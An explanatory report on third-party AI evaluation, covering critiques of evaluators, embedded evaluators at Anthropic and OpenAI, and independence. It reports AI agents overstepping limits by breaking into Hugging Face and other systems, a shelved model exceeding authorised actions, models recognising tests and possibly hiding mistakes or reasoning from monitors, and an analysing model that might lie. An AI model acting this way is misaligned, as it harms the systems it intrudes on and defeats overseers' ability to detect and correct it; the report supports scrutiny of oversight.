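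Some critics think the problem goes far beyond poor disclosure. In March 2026, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, published *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post subtitled *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The adviser argued that the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute should get no further money or attention, and perhaps should stop.

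The first objection is that evaluations depend on rules that don't exist. Apollo had published an account of how its work was meant to reduce risk. The account's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits, and would require action when an evaluation raised concerns. The adviser said no such regulations existed, and knew of no model that a company had blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. On this view, evaluators also draw money and talented people away from campaigns for the laws that would make their work useful.

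The second objection is about the burden of proof. Many leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how to prevent it. The adviser thought companies should therefore have to show that their research is safe before they continue. Outside evaluators instead let development go ahead until someone proves that a particular model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute says its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to label any system "safe".

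The third objection is that evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether evaluators get access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. The adviser said insiders had described being unable to criticise companies publicly for fear of losing access. Evaluators advertise the companies they work with as partners, and many of their staff used to work for those companies. The adviser also believed people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. If so, evaluators could contribute to safety-washing without publishing a reassuring result.

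Leicht is much more sympathetic to evaluations and wants them to inform policy, but he worries about some of the same incentives. When OpenAI's o1 was a current model, he noted that some funders supported both evaluators and the supposedly independent policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations. Opponents could easily portray those groups as lobbying for their sister organisations' income.

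He also thought that evaluators had too much incentive to look for dramatic results. A headline that a model "can" deceive people is almost as striking if it does so in 1% of tests as in 50%. People who already worry about AI take such a result as proof of danger, while sceptics reply that the testers told the model to misbehave, so it is a poor basis for a legal threshold.

Leicht's most important point is that if evaluators report worrying findings and companies release their models anyway, everyone gets used to doing nothing. Suppose evaluators warn about H-3, Halden releases it, and no disaster follows. When they warn about H-4, Halden can point out that the evaluators were worried last time too. The warning about H-3 may have been reasonable, for example if it concerned a trend that would become dangerous only in later models, but the public is unlikely to remember that.

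Leicht recommended that evaluators, or somebody who combines their results, give a clear verdict, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and say whether a finding concerns the current model or the direction of progress. METR comes fairly close to this in its review of the sabotage report, where it states plainly whether it agrees with each of Anthropic's main claims. Leicht would also separate the businesses that run evaluations from the bodies that decide when to require them. Government institutes or civil society groups would hire the evaluators, so developers wouldn't be their customers.

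### The replies

Commenters on the March 2026 post disputed all three objections. One answered the claim about missing regulations by listing the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53, a Texas law and a South Korean one, and believed that evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the safety and security chapter of the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act calls for external evaluations of systemic risks.

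The EU code is the best of these examples, though companies can choose whether to sign it. The others need checking, because a law can regulate AI without requiring an outside test or any response to a bad result. Under SB 53, a large developer must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it could truthfully answer "not at all". Staufer and colleagues checked whether regulations in six jurisdictions called for the information on an audit card. The EU's Act and draft code covered every item, South Korea's law covered none, and only the EU's rules called for evaluators to report what access they had. The RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq in April 2026. So the adviser was wrong that no rules require outside evaluation, but right that a developer in most places could ignore an unfavourable one.

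The commenters' better argument was that evaluators make enforceable laws possible. Legislators are more willing to require a test if somebody already knows how to run it. One commenter called this a chicken-and-egg problem and said the main alternative is to create a powerful agency and let it work out the technical details later. That needs more political will and may produce bureaucracy with little effect. Another commenter compared AI with medicines. The United States didn't make manufacturers prove that drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster caused a public outcry and earlier laws laid the groundwork.

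The history of drug regulation also partly supports the adviser, since public alarm was necessary too. A sympathetic commenter argued that evaluators may reduce public alarm about AI. Someone who hardly follows AI may hear that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, stop worrying, and later regret having listened. An accurate result could plausibly mislead people this way, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how often it happens. Evaluators could make it less likely by stating how soon they expect the result to be out of date.

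On the burden of proof, one commenter replied that people who want a new law always have to persuade legislators, whether or not evaluators exist. That is true, but it doesn't answer the adviser's point about what evaluators lead the public to expect. METR's 2025 review is a better answer because Anthropic carried the burden of proof. The company argued that its models posed little risk, and METR looked for flaws in the argument. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and it wouldn't have had to do anything if METR had rejected the argument.

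The same review is some evidence against the claim that evaluators dare not criticise companies. METR published three significant disagreements with Anthropic and still got to review the company's report on Opus 4.6 a few months later. The adviser could reply that METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and that we don't yet know whether it would keep its access after judging a model too dangerous to release.

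The dispute was most heated over personal ties. The adviser had mentioned that a head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter called this innuendo, since the two had shared the house nine years earlier and the post gave no example of biased work. Another said expertise is rare and financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. The adviser answered that evidence can be useful without being conclusive, and that people tend to hide bad behaviour, so outsiders have to rely on what they can see. A third commenter thought evaluators and developers belonged to one social circle with similar beliefs, and wanted at least some evaluators from outside it.

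An old friendship is weak evidence that a particular report is biased. Money and contracts are stronger evidence, and readers can ask about them without prying into anyone's private life. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI (METR, *Beth Barnes*). She told AXRP that when she left in 2022 she signed a secret agreement not to disparage the company. She also kept some equity, pledged 80% of it to charity, and had sold all of it by the end of 2023. She may still have had a financial interest in OpenAI when her team tested GPT-4.

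Barnes had understood that the agreement didn't prevent her from making true and reasonable criticisms, and she said she had more or less forgotten about it. She also pointed out that METR's non-disclosure agreements restricted her far more, because they already covered anything she learned privately. Nothing in her account suggests that she softened the GPT-4 results. But a reader in 2023 deciding how much weight to give ARC's name would have wanted to know about the equity and the agreement, and an audit card would have been the natural place to disclose them.

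### Audit laws and a shelved model

Later events give some support to both sides. Illinois now has an audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. People who said evaluators were preparing the way for regulation can fairly cite both measures, since a legislature can't sensibly require audits or register auditors if nobody knows how to audit AI.

How well such laws address the adviser's concerns depends on their terms. Readers can use a registry to identify an auditor, but registration doesn't give the auditor access to a model, and a developer could advertise a registered auditor's name just as it could a charity's logo. Barnes told AXRP in 2024 that nobody should rely on METR for oversight until evaluators were guaranteed enough access for a meaningful test and were allowed to disclose something about the results. Those are good conditions to look for in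 any audit law, and the adviser would add that a bad result must have consequences. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because a law that leaves both to the developer brings more business to auditors who please their clients.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an awkward case for both sides. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In the company's internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The adviser had argued that evaluations make sense only where the law forbids companies to release dangerous systems, but OpenAI apparently held back a flagship product because of its own test results, without any reported legal order.

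But the tests were OpenAI's own, so the case is no evidence that outside evaluators can stop a release. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, METR had investigated their behaviour, and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A developer under less scrutiny might have released a model with the same test results.

Shelving a model is still better evidence of caution than publishing a test, because the developer loses sales. Outsiders can't judge how often OpenAI's internal tests have produced similar warnings about models it went on to release. An outside evaluator could tell them only if it saw the results of internal tests, including those for models already on sale, and could publish what it learned.

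## Judging evaluators placed inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access meant to be close to an employee's. These evaluators could see internal test results that are never published. But the company still decides what they may see, and the word "embedded" may lead readers to think they have more access than they do.

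### Why evaluators wanted to come inside

Outside testing usually starts when a model is almost ready for release, and by then the model may be good at recognising tests. This evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests, so Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

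Training records would help too. If an early version of H-3 hid its mistakes, and Halden kept training it until the problem no longer showed up, the finished model would pass an outside test for honesty. An evaluator who had seen the training records would know to ask whether H-3 had become honest or had only got better at hiding mistakes.

A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm a model does during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators inside a company can follow decisions about training and deployment, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Testing the finished H-3 could not show whether Halden had ignored its own rules while building it.

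Apollo Research has also explained that developers benefit because an outsider can review secret material and publish only the conclusion, "lending credibility to the developers' claims" without exposing anything sensitive. This can be useful, but it can also give developers credibility they haven't earned, because readers who can't see the evidence have to take the evaluator's word for it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

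The investigation of the July attack was an early trial of this kind of work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists as contributors Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

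OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days at the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on less complete records.

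OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week when the agents attacked Hugging Face, although the agents had been getting into other systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article adds that OpenAI's own 38-page report touched on the whole period, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages. Readers therefore have an independent account of one week and have to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

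Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged in their report that AI agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. The team didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have caught any lies. Wide access to records is therefore less useful than it seems if evaluators have to depend on the developer's own model to read them.

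OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redaction choices.

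Despite that admission, METR and Redwood published alarming details about a company that had let them in, so evaluators can report bad news even when they work on a developer's terms. But a reader can't tell which passages would have been harsher if the researchers had not been thinking about being invited back. OpenAI paid METR nothing, so money wasn't the problem here.

METR had asked for more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why an agent had misbehaved as well as what it had done.

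### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators in. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Its staff will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", including direct conversations with staff. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details were undecided. Accenture announced that it was assembling the team, which would work "alongside Anthropic's internal teams".

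Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described the money as building capacity in independent evaluation, and Accenture described it as investment in AI safety, which could cover much more, so neither investment amounts to a $1 billion budget for checking Anthropic. Separately, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

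Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it doesn't need Anthropic to survive. But if Faculty's evaluators found something terrible in Claude, they would damage a product their parent company helps sell.

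The right to publish is the least settled part of the deal. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of its talks.

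Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But while getting to know a new firm, it reserved the right to comment on and approve the firm's reports. Reuters doesn't say which rule applies to Accenture. If the second does, Anthropic can approve the reports of an evaluator that it chose, pays and does other business with, so a favourable report would deserve little extra trust.

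Anthropic's agreement with Accenture lets Accenture work for other developers and lets Anthropic add other evaluators, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation. METR has already tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text. METR also stated that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment.

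### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The access differs greatly between the four firms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Length | Payment | Publication |
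|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards, assess alignment | Promised to be like an employee's, details open | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays | Anthropic may approve reports by firms new to it |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Four months, six people | – | Two reports, after redaction |
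| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records | – | METR takes no money from AI companies | After redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in early 2027 | – | Nothing about models that stay internal |
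| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", not further defined | – | – | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

A dash marks details missing from the accounts by ITPro, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio. The missing fee information matters most because it would show whether OpenAI pays the people judging it. METR has a general policy of taking no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

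OpenAI has considerable control over people as well as documents. Mother Jones reported after the announcement that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

An approved list can easily exclude the people who know about a problem. Suppose Halden has 500 employees, ten of whom know that a safeguard on H-3 keeps failing, and an evaluator may interview 20 people. An evaluator that picks them at random has about a one in three chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If Halden picks them, the chance could be as low as zero, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether Halden had left the ten out on purpose.

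Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. OpenAI can refuse to confirm it, but Apollo may then tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

The redaction terms are similar. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how much the redactions matter. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These reasons are legitimate but broad enough to cover almost anything a company would rather not show. Apollo has said it will list the questions it couldn't assess, and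 that list is worth reading before the conclusions.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but many researchers thought the November terms fell far short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, which employees use to message one another.

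Mother Jones objected that the arrangement isn't independent, because OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators examine and can set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi was more positive. He thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four good partners for useful work, but that their access was "nothing like employee level". He also noticed that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although Anthropic had listed such checks among the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

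OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its current safety claims.

There are good reasons not to give every evaluator full access. Apollo Research commits in its published norms to sharing sensitive information with as few people as is practical, and OpenAI could cite the same principle to defend its limits. But giving evaluators only the access they need works only if they have a strong say in what they need. In October, METR proposed that people studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee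 studying similar questions. It also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and an analysis of incidents inside the company. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

OpenAI deserves credit for that footnote, and a careful reader of the terms won't badly misunderstand them. The risk of safety-washing comes from Altman's September promise, which is easier to remember than the caveats, as was the news that ARC had tested GPT-4. OpenAI could correct the impression by saying plainly that this first phase doesn't provide employee-like access. According to thezvi, it instead linked the agreements to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

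The accord is much easier to satisfy. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September and agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and it does not specify how such a review should work. OpenAI's four agreements plausibly meet that standard, but a much weaker arrangement with a single friendly firm might too, so a developer's claim to comply with the accord should hardly change anyone's opinion of the developer.

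#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

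OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside evaluators. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who helps an evaluator may pass on information that a company's policies protect. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is widespread, even an approved employee will volunteer less, regardless of who is right, and an evaluator may mistake caution for a lack of problems. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for it.

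Balesni also said that in his last week he saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's public promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

### The open letter and commercial ties

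On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The signatories, who later numbered more than 200, included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the field. They wanted evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings, and protection from retaliation. An evaluating organisation should also meet three conditions on money:

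- AI companies don't own or govern it.
- It does no other significant business with them.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that it formally fails the third, since Anthropic hasn't said it would pay more for a good verdict. But even without such a clause, a firm that hopes for years of further work knows which findings its client would prefer.

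Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it. thezvi thought Goodfire's project looked a lot like contract work, which seems right, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

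Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. These rules are sensible, but an evaluation firm could follow the first and still get half its income from the company it evaluates. The letter's conditions apply to the whole organisation, so a reader should ask for both those conditions and Apollo's rules.

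David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has at least become less likely to need anyone's fees. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

### Who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial provides much better evidence about auditors' pay than the anecdotes on which most arguments rest, such as the popular example of Arthur Andersen staying quiet to keep Enron as a large client.

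Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran for two years. The other half carried on as before. Under the new system:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
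2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to see whether the auditors had told the truth.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just inside the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. About 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%. The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

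The trial is strong evidence that auditors report differently when the company they are auditing no longer picks and pays them. This conflict of interest may be a worse problem in AI, because biased verdicts are harder to expose. An engineer can check an auditor's report by repeating the measurement at a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is aligned.

METR and Apollo may have more reason to report honestly than the auditors in Gujarat did. Those auditors did routine work for a regulator and had little public reputation to protect, whereas METR or Apollo could lose most of its value if people caught it hiding a danger. But the regulator could punish a factory that failed its audit, while nobody has to act on a bad report from OpenAI's four evaluators. Even completely honest reporting might therefore change a developer's behaviour less than it changed the factories'.

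The researchers also changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. This matters for METR, which funds its own work, because OpenAI still chose it, set its scope and can decide not to invite it back. METR worked for free in the Hugging Face investigation and still worried about future access. A pooled fund like the one Anthropic favours would leave the same problem unless somebody other than the developer also assigned the evaluators.

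Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, but repeat checks should be feasible. A second evaluator could redo a small, randomly chosen part of Faculty's tests at Anthropic. This would be useful even if it found few errors, because Faculty's staff would know in advance that someone might check their work.

Some American politicians want the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations, and OpenAI supports that part of it. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed the model, told CNBC that evaluators might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs' business. The threat of losing a licence gives evaluators a reason not to do this. But Gujarat's factories also used auditors under a state scheme, and the scheme didn't prevent false reports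 while the factories chose and paid the auditors.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Even an honest, independent evaluator can vouch only for what it has examined. In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that people often group together as "auditing". One is generating facts, for example by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The other is analysing evidence, or judging what the known facts imply about risk. He counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysis, because METR mostly examined an argument and evidence that Anthropic supplied.

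Testing and analysis need different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should always do both. He expects developers to produce most of the relevant facts. If so, an analyst's verdict can be no more reliable than the company's records, and test results make up only a small part of the overall case.

Faculty's tests of Claude's models and safeguards would mostly produce facts, such as whether a safeguard withstood certain attacks. They could not establish that Anthropic is a careful company. To judge that, Faculty would also have to examine the company's decisions and commitments, as Anthropic suggests embedded evaluators can do.

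METR's first project at OpenAI would examine a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Any misbehaviour it finds would be valuable evidence. If it finds little, OpenAI could fairly quote the result as evidence about that run, but not about its other models.

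Transluce's job is more like an analyst's, because it will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. A favourable report would be a recommendation of the tests, not of any model that passed them. The follow-up planned for early 2027 would also cover how test results affect decisions to release models, which might finally show outsiders whether a bad result ever stops a release. Goodfire will produce facts too, but readers can't give OpenAI much credit for findings that may stay inside the company.

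Apollo will do both jobs. It plans to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because clean monitoring records mean little if a model can hide its reasoning. The first two are negative claims, which a four-month study of selected material can support but not prove.

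Shlegeris also uses the term "evidence-laundering" for what Apollo described as lending credibility, where a conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. He means no criticism by the term and may change it. If an evaluator writes "the monitor missed 12 of 200 planted attempts", readers need only believe that it isn't lying. To accept "based on private evidence, the monitor looks adequate", they must also trust its judgement and independence. Accenture's business ties or OpenAI's power to redact would most weaken readers' trust in the second kind of statement.

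When a company withholds evidence, evaluators can assume the worst, which gives the company a reason to disclose more, or give their best guess, which rewards it for hiding bad news. Shlegeris sees a drawback to assuming the worst. AI Lab Watch once rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An embedded evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by giving its best guess and stating exactly what the company refused to show. Apollo's terms let it do roughly that, if OpenAI's redactions still let readers understand what is missing.
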